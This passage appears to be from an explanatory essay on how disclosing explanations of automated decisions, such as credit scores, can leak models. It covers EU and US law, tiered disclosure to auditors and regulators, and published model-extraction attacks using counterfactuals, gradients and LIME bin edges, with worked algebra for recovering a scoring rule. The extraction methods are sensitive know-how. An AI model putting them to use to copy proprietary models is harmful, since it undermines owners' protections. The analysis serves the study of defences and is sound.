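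Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to using secrecy as the main defence. An owner who relies on secrecy may feel safe and neglect the flaws, which remain whether or not they are published. Outsiders who are free to look will find some of these flaws first and report them. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, requires competitors for a new encryption standard to publish their designs so that everyone can try to break them.

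They also describe how published attacks changed the way organisations handle personal data. Companies and governments used to release "anonymised" records, such as film-viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers showed in studies from around 2000 onward that they could identify people in such records, and organisations became more cautious. This gives mixed support for pooling, because outside scrutiny exposed a false assurance, but the data were already public and nobody could withdraw them.

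The parallel with AI is closest in how owners treat outside investigators. Software companies often used to threaten legal action against people who reported flaws, but many now pay for such reports. Hall and colleagues find that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools still prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws. A ban on comparing explanations would similarly stop the people best placed to notice a fault from looking for it.

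People who are free to examine a model may not do so. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who cautions that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the problems found. OpenSCHUFA needed two non-profits, two newsrooms and thousands of volunteers, and few models will attract that much attention.

### A scoring rule has no key

Kerckhoffs' principle works for a cipher because the method, which everyone may know, is separate from the key, a random number that stays secret. If the key leaks, its owner generates another and keeps the same method.

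The toy bank could tell everyone with little risk that it uses a weighted sum of income and debt. The weights and cut-off would then have to serve as the key. They make a poor key because every decision the bank makes reveals something about them, whereas a good cipher's output reveals practically nothing about its key. The bank also cannot replace them at random when they leak, because they are useful only while they reflect who repays.

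Hall and colleagues concede that publishing the metrics an AI system optimises can also invite gaming, and they know of no good parallel in security research. They still favour disclosure, because nobody can properly analyse a system without its metrics. But this means weighing the benefit of better analysis against the risk of gaming, whereas a cipher's designer gives up almost nothing by publishing the method.

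Part of the security argument still applies. Because using a scoring rule reveals information about it, its owner has even more reason than a cipher's designer to plan for outsiders to know it. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest preparing for this by scoring people on things that cause the outcome. A health insurer that rewards gym membership will attract people who join and never go, while one that rewards exercise gets healthier customers even if they know the rule. A lender can only partly follow this advice, because some useful predictors of repayment don't cause it.

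They are less convincing on trade secrets. They would have credit bureaus disclose every feature and its weight but keep the source code secret, and they say that competitors could not then copy the method. But the features and weights of a points system are its method, so disclosing them would reveal it. Their better argument is that knowing an algorithm does not give anyone the organisation needed to use it. A rival with SCHUFA's points table would still need the records of 68 million people to score them. Someone who has copied a language model's abilities needs nothing more from the original's owner, so the case for unrestricted pooling is much weaker for language models.

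Computer security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the developer first, allow time for a repair and then publish. Applicants who discovered discrimination by comparing letters could adopt the same compromise. They could also publish the refusal rates without publishing a reconstruction of the rule. OpenSCHUFA's main findings were of this kind and did not require the formula.

The letters themselves are harder to control. According to waackph's *Case study about the influence of social dimensions on solvency scores*, *Der Spiegel*'s journalists later provided OpenSCHUFA's records for a master's thesis on social bias in the scores. The donors would probably have welcomed this use, but a competitor could learn from the same records.

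## The case for giving each recipient a different explanation

A refused applicant, an auditor and a regulator need explanations for different purposes. The woman from the district that the toy bank secretly excludes wants to know why it turned her down, so that she can correct an error or contest the decision. An auditor wants to run the model on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in where they live. A regulator who suspects that the bank hid the exclusion may need to read the code. Supporters of tiered disclosure would give each recipient what their task requires, and impose stricter confidentiality duties on those who receive more. Cofone and Strandburg suggest a version of this, in which auditors and expert agencies should see material unsuited to general release.

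Supporters think giving each recipient a different explanation can satisfy most of what the other two camps want. Owners mainly fear that detailed material will be released, and advocates of pooling mainly want someone to compare many cases. A regulator can compare many cases without publishing any of them. Confidentiality duties also work better on a few professional recipients than on the public. A bank cannot monitor a million applicants, but it can sue an auditor who leaks its files, and the auditor would also lose other clients.

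| Recipient | Purpose | Content | Duty | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Understand, correct or contest a decision | Main reasons, the data used, what would have changed the result | Usually none | Thousands of people can compare what they received |
| Business using someone else's model | Make decisions and explain them | Documentation and reasons for individual decisions | Contract | It may also deal with the owner's rivals |
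| Auditor hired by the owner | Test for errors, discrimination or danger | Freedom to run the model on chosen inputs, sometimes code and data | Non-disclosure agreement | It may work for rivals, or be unable to publish what it finds |
| Regulator | Check that the owner obeys the law | Whatever the investigation needs, including code | Secrecy imposed by law | It may share files with other agencies |
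| Court | Settle a dispute | The claimed secret and, if needed, other people's data | Limits on who sees the documents | It may have to pass some of the material to the other side |

European law already has much of this structure, and a dispute over a cheap phone contract has done a good deal to define it.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, based on an automated assessment of her finances by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

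According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it, which the court considered too little for her to understand how the score came about. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had done enough. CK had to sue again to have the court's decision enforced.

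The Vienna court that heard this second case asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Those items would completely specify a model as simple as the toy bank's. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. This would in effect have required the company to pool other people's results for her.

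The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment sent to the operator treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court took this as a clear sign that the information was false, and asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, what CK was entitled to.

### What counts as meaningful information

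When a decision rests solely on automated processing and seriously affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this in February 2025 as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the owner actually applied to the person's data. Its main argument was that this right is meant to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible.

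A more detailed explanation may therefore be worse. An owner does not meet the duty by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step, since most people could not follow either. The owner also cannot avoid the duty by claiming that its model is too complicated to explain. In CK's case, the company must also explain why the assessment it sent to the operator differed from the one it showed her.

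The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation or close to one. The Vienna court could find such a statement sufficient, but owners elsewhere may use other forms, and a court might want more in another case. This form matters for pooling because a counterfactual, unlike a bare list of reasons, reveals a point on the decision boundary.

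This part of the ruling is encouraging for supporters of tiers because it distinguishes an explanation fit for the person affected from a specification fit for an expert, and does not let an owner replace one with the other. But the judgment does not require the person to keep the explanation confidential, so CK could post hers on a forum.

### When the owner claims a trade secret

EU law protects business information as a trade secret if people in the relevant trade do not generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula could well qualify.

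Before the judgment, Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if the access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country may not settle the outcome in advance. If an owner believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The owner's interests should not prevent the person from learning anything.

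This gives owners a reason not to claim secrecy too readily. An owner that refuses to explain on grounds of secrecy has to show its formula to an official, but it can keep the formula private if it writes an adequate plain-language explanation.

The data protection official who receives it must also keep confidential information secret, both during and after their time in office. The EU's trade secrets directive lets courts restrict documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and the lawyers. However, those powers are for lawsuits about the misuse of secrets, and CK's was about access to an explanation. For cases like hers, the Court of Justice relied on its earlier rulings about personal data in court proceedings, which let a judge look at disputed material before deciding who else may see it.

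The list of other people's scores shows how the procedure could replace pooling by recipients. If the company objects that the list contains third parties' data, it must give the data to the authority or court, which can then compare CK's score with the others. How well this substitutes for pooling depends on whether the authority has the staff and inclination to make the comparison. It has less motive to do so than applicants who suspect discrimination.

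It is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the European judgment. The Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself, so the case then went back to Vienna (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Few people would persist for that long over a €10 phone contract, though later claimants should benefit from the ruling.

The GDPR may also change. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 that were still under negotiation when separate changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026.

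### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. The text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A person can ask the organisation that made a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk. The list covers areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, but the right does not extend to systems for running critical infrastructure.

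Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 may help people whose cases the GDPR right does not cover, such as a borrower refused by a loan officer who made the final decision after looking at a model's score.

The duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system, which may have bought it from a vendor. A bank, for example, cannot explain a vendor's model without learning something about it from the vendor. The right to an explanation therefore makes the bank a recipient too, and the bank may also be negotiating with the vendor's competitors.

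Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Because the right under Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, it is hard to use for these systems until the classification takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

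Another provision exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a bank that already uses a credit model today might not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation even in 2028, if it doesn't significantly change the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Courts may read these provisions more generously, but a borrower who is refused credit should probably not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

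### The duty of confidence under the AI Act

Article 78, which sets the terms for the upper tiers, has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires the European Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may ask only for strictly necessary data, must secure what they receive, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

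The deletion rule helps prevent pooling over time, because an authority that destroys its file on a 2026 model cannot combine it with one on the 2028 version. But the rule lets an authority keep what it thinks it still needs, and one that expects a lawsuit or a repeat investigation has grounds to keep a file for years.

The legal position of an auditor that a company hires voluntarily is less certain. If the auditor's work is unrelated to the AI Act, Article 78 probably does not apply, and the duty of confidence comes from the contract.

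### Credit notices in the United States

US law sets a minimum for the lowest tier. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require adverse action notices. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains that the reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that fears recipients will pool their explanations can leave out the numbers, but it cannot lawfully give vague reasons or reasons that played no part in the decision.

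The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, twice explained what this meant for lenders that use AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covered the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders using complex models often cannot rely on that checklist. If the toy bank's model marked an applicant down for the shops where she uses her card, and the checklist had no such reason, the bank could not tick "insufficient income" just because it seemed the nearest match.

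The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' content. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, wrote in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

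Later developments are unclear. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject on 5 May 2026. The subject and the final "03" match the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the report may be mistaken. The standing of the 2023 circular is also uncertain. Regardless, lenders must give accurate and specific reasons because the Act and Regulation B require them.

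Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of them to the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that hit one group much harder than another. Applicants can still compare notices and discover that a bank refuses more women than men, but under Regulation B that gap alone is now much less useful to them. They would have a greater need for evidence about how the model works, which only the upper tiers can see.

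### How auditors and evaluators get access

An outside auditor can query the model remotely, work with it under the owner's supervision, or take a copy of the relevant files. Remote querying is riskier than owners may assume, because an auditor who can submit any input is in the same position as a coordinated attacker with many accounts. An audit for discrimination, for example, might involve thousands of invented applications. An owner that offers remote access therefore needs to log the queries and agree what happens to the answers.

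Supervised or on-site access makes copying harder because the files stay on the owner's machines, but an auditor can still remember what she learned. Such access also lets the owner watch what the auditor tests, which a dishonest owner could use to prepare.

The AI Act uses several of these methods. To evaluate a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. For the other systems it supervises directly, the Commission's AI Office can carry out inspections, order companies to explain their systems, and bring in outside auditors.

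The most restrictive terms apply when a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system in certain sensitive areas. The technical documentation must stay on that authority's premises. Inspectors can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may handle either. Other owners of very sensitive models could set similar terms by contract.

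Private evaluators negotiate their own terms, which usually include a non-disclosure agreement. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of OpenAI's agents. It reported on the agents' reasoning and their exchanges with one another, which is much more than an ordinary customer sees. The evaluator's right to publish matters as much as what the company shows it, because an evaluator that sees everything but needs permission to report any of it gives the public little more than the company's own word.

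More auditors will soon hold this kind of material. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. An auditor that returns each year can see how a developer's methods change. If only a few firms have the skill to do these audits, the same firms will probably audit several competing developers.

### When one tier's material completes another's

Owners tend to assess each tier separately, so they can badly underestimate what recipients learn by combining explanations. Suppose an auditor publishes a report stating that the toy bank counts a dollar of debt one and a half times as much as a dollar of income. This alone does not reveal who gets a loan. But suppose the bank also wrote to an applicant with an income of $50,000 that she would have got a loan with debts of $20,000. Since 50,000 − 1.5 × 20,000 = 20,000, anyone with both the report and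 the letter can work out the bank's whole rule, which is to lend whenever income minus one and a half times debt is at least $20,000.

Applicants who compared only their letters needed two to learn this much. A report giving the features' relative weights reduces the number of letters needed, and the reduction is greater for larger models. For a linear rule over 87 features, the report would cut the number from 87 to one.

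An owner can reduce this risk by nesting the tiers, so that each contains everything in the tier below. An auditor who already has the full rule learns nothing about it from an applicant's letter. Collusion between tiers then reveals no more than a leak from the highest tier involved. The published report was dangerous because it moved material from the auditor's tier down to the public's, where people could combine it with applicants' letters. Before publishing a summary, the owner or auditor should check what it reveals when combined with the letters already sent.

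Nesting does not stop recipients in the same tier from pooling their explanations. If 10,000 refused applicants each hold a different counterfactual, tiered disclosure limits what each letter contains but not how many letters people can combine. This is probably the main weakness of tiers, since the lowest tier has by far the most recipients and the lightest duties.

An owner might give some applicants reasons and others counterfactuals. Their letters would then be harder to combine, but the applicants would also find it harder to notice that the bank treats them differently. Every letter would still have to meet the legal standard for accuracy and clarity.

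Leaks from the lowest tier can also weaken the legal protection of the tiers above. Information stops being a trade secret if people in the trade come to know it or can easily get it. Under the EU directive, a confidentiality duty imposed in a trade-secret lawsuit then lapses. If rivals could easily work out the toy bank's rule from letters posted online, the bank might no longer be able to stop a former litigant from disclosing the rule.

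### Auditors with several clients and agencies that share files

There is no well-known documented case of regulators or auditors pooling explanations to copy a model. The concern rests on the information they hold and whom they work for. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way, because both groups work in private and a model owner who discovered a leak might prefer to settle quietly.

Auditors have the clearer opportunity to pass information between competitors. Suppose an auditor learns from one lender that the regularity of rent payments predicts defaults unusually well. If a rival later asks why its own model performs poorly, the auditor can suggest looking at rent payments without handing over a file, and perhaps without realising where the idea came from. A non-disclosure agreement forbids this, but the first lender would find it very hard to prove. Using separate teams for competing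 clients would help, though it would add some costs for small firms. Cryptographic proofs might let an auditor confirm some properties of a model without seeing it.

Regulators have less use for a copy of a credit model, but they face a different problem because the law expects them to share information. The amended AI Act requires the AI Office to pass the results of certain monitoring to the relevant national authorities. National authorities that supervise AI products must exchange information with the bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights. The confidentiality duty expressly does not affect these exchanges, and it allows confidential information to go to regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

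Each transfer has a good justification. An equality body, for example, cannot investigate the toy bank's excluded district without the file. But each transfer also adds a place from which the file could leak. If authorities in all 27 member states held a copy, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and only some authorities would normally receive any one file, but the calculation shows why an owner should ask who else will get its documents as well as how careful the first recipient is.

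A company under investigation by the AI Office also has a right to see its case file, on negotiated terms that protect other people's business secrets. If the file contains a competitor's documents, that protection depends on someone removing the right passages.

### Findings that stay confidential

A duty of confidence can protect an owner from embarrassment as well as from copying. If an auditor finds the toy bank's excluded district but her contract forbids her to disclose anything she learns, the applicants there will keep receiving letters about their debts. She also has a financial reason not to press the bank about it, because the bank chose her and pays her, as German credit bureaus did with the experts who reviewed their scoring.

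The AI Act deals with this better for public authorities than for private auditors. An authority that finds a high-risk system in breach must order the operator to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and the main findings, while taking confidential information into account. The EU's whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act, which could include an auditor's employee. These provisions will do little for credit applicants until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

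In a private audit, the contract has to serve the same purpose. It can keep the code, weights and data secret while allowing the auditor to publish her conclusions, and it can let her report suspected illegality to a regulator without the owner's consent. She could say that the bank's model refuses everyone from one district without revealing the bank's trade secret. The owner may still argue that a finding reveals too much, for example if it gives the relative weights of debt and income, so the contract should name someone other than the owner to settle such disagreements.

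Regulators should also check what the lower tiers receive. In CK's case, the sign of trouble was that the favourable information the company sent her contradicted the operator's refusal. An official who saw only the company's formula might have found nothing wrong with it. A regulator could test whether the reasons in the toy bank's letters were true by collecting a few hundred of them and rerunning the matching applications through the model.

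## How much of a model pooled explanations reveal

If a model is simple and its explanations are exact, a few refusal letters can reveal all of it. Suppose the toy bank starts to count years in employment as well as income and debts. With money in tens of thousands of dollars, it now approves an applicant when

2 × income − 3 × debts + years employed − 4 ≥ 0

This is the bank's old rule with one feature added. The bank refuses three applicants and tells each of them one change that would have been just enough for approval.

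| Applicant | Income | Debts | Years | Score | What would have brought approval | Boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | An income of 3 | (3, 1, 1) |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 | Debts of 2 | (4, 2, 2) |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 years in work | (1, 0, 2) |

The applicants do not see their scores. They compare letters and guess that the bank adds up weighted features, with unknown weights a, b and c and an unknown cut-off k. Anyone exactly on the decision boundary has a total of k, so the letters give three equations:

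3a + b + c = k

4a + 2b + 2c = k

a + 2c = k

Doubling the top equation and subtracting the middle one leaves 2a = k, so a is k/2. The bottom equation then gives c = k/4, and the top one gives b = −3k/4. If the applicants set k to 4, they get the bank's weights of 2, −3 and 1. Any other positive k would produce the same decisions, because it scales the weights and the cut-off together. The applicants can rule out a negative k, because it would swap approvals and refusals and they know that the bank refused them.

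### Less exact letters and less simple models

Real letters are rarely this exact. Suppose the bank adds a small margin and tells Ana that she needed $31,000 when $30,000 would have been enough. The same algebra now gives weights of 1.82, −2.73 and 1.09, so a 3 per cent error in one number changes every weight by about 9 per cent. The errors in the weights would be larger if the applicants had similar finances, because small errors matter more when the boundary points lie close together. More letters help if they come from varied people, because each rounded letter confines the boundary to a narrow band, and few rules can pass through hundreds of such bands.

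A rule with more features takes more letters to work out. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note that p linearly independent boundary points determine a linear rule over p features. This covers logistic regression, a common way of scoring loans. Points are linearly independent if none of them can be built from the others by scaling and adding. Even a large group's points can fail this condition. If everyone who compared letters had been in work for two years, they could learn that applicants with that work history need 2 × income − 3 × debts to be at least 2. They could not learn how the bank treats anyone with a different work history, however many such applicants joined the group.

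If the boundary is curved, three points still determine a flat surface, but it matches the boundary well only near those points. The applicants could notice the problem with a fourth letter, because its boundary point would probably not fit their equation. They could then collect more letters and approximate the boundary with a more flexible rule. The boundary of an ensemble of 250 decision trees is made of a great many small flat pieces, and each letter gives a point on only one of them.

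### When one explanation is enough

Ana would not have needed the others if the bank had sent her the gradient, (2, −3, 1), and her score, −2. The gradient would have given her the weights. Her weighted inputs add up to 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 1 = 2, so the constant must be −4 to give a score of −2.

One counterfactual can reveal just as much. The letters above each changed a single feature. Suppose the bank instead told Ana the nearest point at which it would approve her, measuring distance in a straight line and treating $10,000 as equivalent to one year. It would tell her to earn $2,857 more, owe $4,286 less and work for another 52 days. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the three changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 2 to −3 to 1. The point she would reach then gives the cut-off. Otto and colleagues prove that one such counterfactual is enough to recover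 a linear rule with any number of features, if the distance measure is smooth and the recipient knows it.

The bank would reveal less if it measured distance by adding up the changes in each feature. The nearest point then comes from changing only the feature with the largest weight, so the bank would tell Ana to owe $6,667 less. She would learn one boundary point and the fact that debts count most. With this distance, an attacker who chooses the inputs needs p + 1 counterfactuals to recover a rule with p features, so the choice of distance can determine whether it takes one letter or 88 to reveal a rule with 87 features. If the bank also builds in some slack, so that a small change in Ana's circumstances would not undo her approval, the attacker needs 88 ordinary decisions as well and has to know how much slack there is.

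### Gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), extends the argument to a neural network with one hidden layer of h units, each of which switches on when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. The attacker moves along a random line through the input space, using binary search to find where the gradient jumps. Each jump equals the weights of the unit that switched, except possibly for their sign. After finding all h jumps, the attacker needs another 2h queries to determine the signs.

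The number of gradients needed grows roughly in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of input features. If the service returns only the network's output, the attacker needs more queries, roughly multiplied by the number of input features. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it does not apply to a network with more hidden units than input features.

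Milli and colleagues also tried a cruder method that works on any network: training a copy to match the gradients they had collected. This attack reached 95 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with 10 gradients, whereas training on labels alone took 1,000 labels. The gap is less surprising given how many numbers a gradient contains. Each image in that dataset has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, whereas a label is one of ten digits. Oksuz and colleagues report that gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten for two larger image networks, with a lower target accuracy.

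Those attacks need suitable inputs to start from. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by training a second network to generate the images. Without explanations, this approach uses most of its queries to estimate how the target's output changes as the image changes, which is the information a gradient gives. Miura and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy reached 81 per cent accuracy after 2.5 million queries with gradients, and that the earlier method needed 20 million queries to match that. After 20 million queries with gradients, the copy reached about 92 per cent, or 0.98 times the original's accuracy.

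Most owners would notice 2.5 million queries, so the result is stronger evidence of the relative value of gradients than of a practical threat. The advantage also depended on using raw gradients. Two common methods smooth or average gradients to make explanations easier to read. Gradients processed this way still helped the attack on simpler images but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

### Counterfactuals

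Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, studied a service that returns a decision, a counterfactual, and the decision for that counterfactual. Each query therefore gives the attacker two labelled examples, one of them close to the decision boundary, and the attacker trains a copy of the model on both. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same output as the original.

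Oksuz and colleagues report a fidelity of about 93 per cent after 1,000 queries on US census records, where the model predicts whether someone has a high income. The attacker knew how common each value of each feature was, such as each age or occupation, but not which values tend to occur together. An attacker who knew nothing about the data could still do better than a conventional attack with full knowledge of it and eight times as many labels. Fidelity improved further when the service offered several different counterfactuals per query, but applicants would want this too, because it gives them a choice of what to change.

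Much of the 93 per cent agreement is easy to reach. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so a copy that always predicted a low income would agree with a good model most of the time. Agreement is harder for the minority with high incomes and for people near the decision boundary, where counterfactuals are most informative.

A copy trained on counterfactuals can put the boundary in the wrong place. If the toy bank refuses someone with debts of $25,000 and says it would have approved debts of $20,000, a learning program may place the cut-off halfway, at $22,500. An attack called DualCF reduces this error by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking for its counterfactual in turn. In this example, that would be a refusal at slightly more than $20,000, which leaves hardly any room for error. A refused applicant could not easily do the same, because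 she would have to reapply with her new finances, and lenders do not normally tell people how they could have been refused.

Attackers can copy decision trees exactly, not just approximately. A tree's boundary consists of cuts on single features, such as "income above $45,000", and a counterfactual that moves an applicant's income to just over $45,000 reveals the exact cut. Khouna and colleagues designed an attack that uses counterfactuals this way to search the input space one region at a time. Oksuz and colleagues report that it recovered whole decision trees and random forests, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older method that doesn't use counterfactuals.

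Khouna and colleagues also checked their copies on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, because a copy can agree with the original on every ordinary case and still lack a branch that no ordinary case reaches. But their attack assumes that the service will return the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer this. For example, a bank that sends each refused applicant one counterfactual does not offer it.

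### Feature attributions

Gradients and counterfactuals give an attacker direct information about the model. Attributions from SHAP or LIME are less direct, and attackers have mostly used them to choose their next queries. AUTOLYCUS, an attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, starts with a few examples, gets explanations for them, changes the features ranked highest in those explanations and queries the results. It then trains a copy of the model on everything it has collected. With 100 queries, the copy closely matched a logistic regression model on breast cancer data. The attack was ineffective on images, where the importance of a single pixel reveals very little.

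The attack's success doesn't establish that the explanations caused it. To find out whether they did, Magara and colleagues tested parts of the attack separately on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model. For most of the tests, they retrained each target model on ten different splits of the data. They distinguished between two things that an explanation gives the attacker.

When Magara and colleagues replaced SHAP's ranking of features by importance with a random choice of features, average fidelity rose by 0.16 percentage points. Replacing LIME's ranking raised it by 0.64 points. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The rankings raised fidelity by as much as 9.8 points in some combinations and lowered it by a similar amount in others.

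The other is a set of bin edges, which only LIME provides. LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges, so an explanation might show that an income "between $30,000 and $45,000" counted against the applicant. The attack tries values just outside that range. This raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points in the best case, compared with taking fixed steps from the applicant's income.

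By default, however, those edges are quartiles of a background dataset, which divide the people in it into four equal groups. They describe how incomes are distributed and are unrelated to where the model's decisions change. An attacker with some similar data can compute nearly the same edges. Magara and colleagues did so for the 12 combinations in which bin edges had clearly helped, and the edges they computed worked as well as the service's. On one dataset, a single example of each class was enough to compute them. The service's edges were clearly better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker had no examples of most classes.

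They then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that does not use explanations. It creates its own bin edges, tries more varied inputs, and searches for the boundary between pairs of examples with different outputs. The table compares fidelity in per cent. The third column is for a logistic regression model that chooses among 17 crops from seven measurements.

| Attack | Explanations used | Crop model | Average of 30 |
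|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | None | 38.9 | 68.8 |
| AUTOLYCUS without bin edges | Ranking | 39.5 | 69.6 |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and bin edges | 80.4 | 76.3 |
| Basic search with home-made bin edges | None | 82.3 | 76.8 |
| CUTPURSE | None | 91.6 | 80.1 |

CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with only categorical features, where bin edges mean little. It could also do worse when limited to 100 queries. All these attackers had some data resembling the target's, knew what type of model they were copying, and saw the model's probability for each class. A lender that discloses only its decisions would reveal less than these attackers were given.

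The finding about rankings is the most reassuring for lenders, since an adverse action notice is roughly a short ranking without numbers. But Magara and colleagues tested only one use of rankings, choosing which features to vary. Rankings might be more useful to an attacker who trained a copy of the model to reproduce both the rankings and the decisions.

### What the explanation itself adds

Magara and colleagues were trying to measure what Oksuz and colleagues call marginal leakage. This is the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it, with everything else equal:

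Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success such as fidelity, A is the attack, o is the model's output and e is the explanation. K is whatever else the attacker knows, and Q is the number of queries allowed. An owner deciding whether to explain the model's decisions needs to know Δ. The success of an attack that uses explanations may be much larger than Δ.

Many papers compare a new attack only with older ones, because researchers usually want to show that theirs is better. But the new attack often has a better search strategy, a better training method or more background data in addition to the explanations, and the whole gain is then attributed to the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues single out a cleaner study by Yan and colleagues, which compared the same design with and without explanations. The gain was at most 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points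 on CIFAR-10, which is far less dramatic than a hundredfold saving in queries.

Query counts can also be misleading. One request for a LIME or SHAP explanation may make the service run its model many times on altered inputs, and counting this as one query hides how much information the answer contains. The comparison of 10 gradients with 1,000 labels has a similar problem. But the number of requests is the right measure for an owner that limits how many requests each customer can make.

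Even a clean measurement depends on which attack the researcher holds fixed. For the crop model, AUTOLYCUS does 40.9 points better with the service's bin edges than without any, which is a large leak by the formula. But an attacker who couldn't get those edges would compute his own and reach 82.3 per cent, slightly more than with the service's. The owner should therefore compare the best attack that uses explanations with the best one that doesn't, although neither may be known yet.

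### Copying a model that gives no explanations

A model can still be copied when explanations are switched off, because its outputs reveal the same facts, though more slowly. Suppose the toy bank releases scores without explanations. Someone who submits Ana's details gets −2. Raising the income by one unit gives 0, raising the debts by one gives −5, and adding a year gives −1. The differences from the original score are 2, −3 and 1, so four scores provide the same information as one gradient. With 87 features, it would take 88 scores. Milli and colleagues use the same technique to adapt their method to networks that return only outputs, which is why the number of queries it needs there rises with the number of features.

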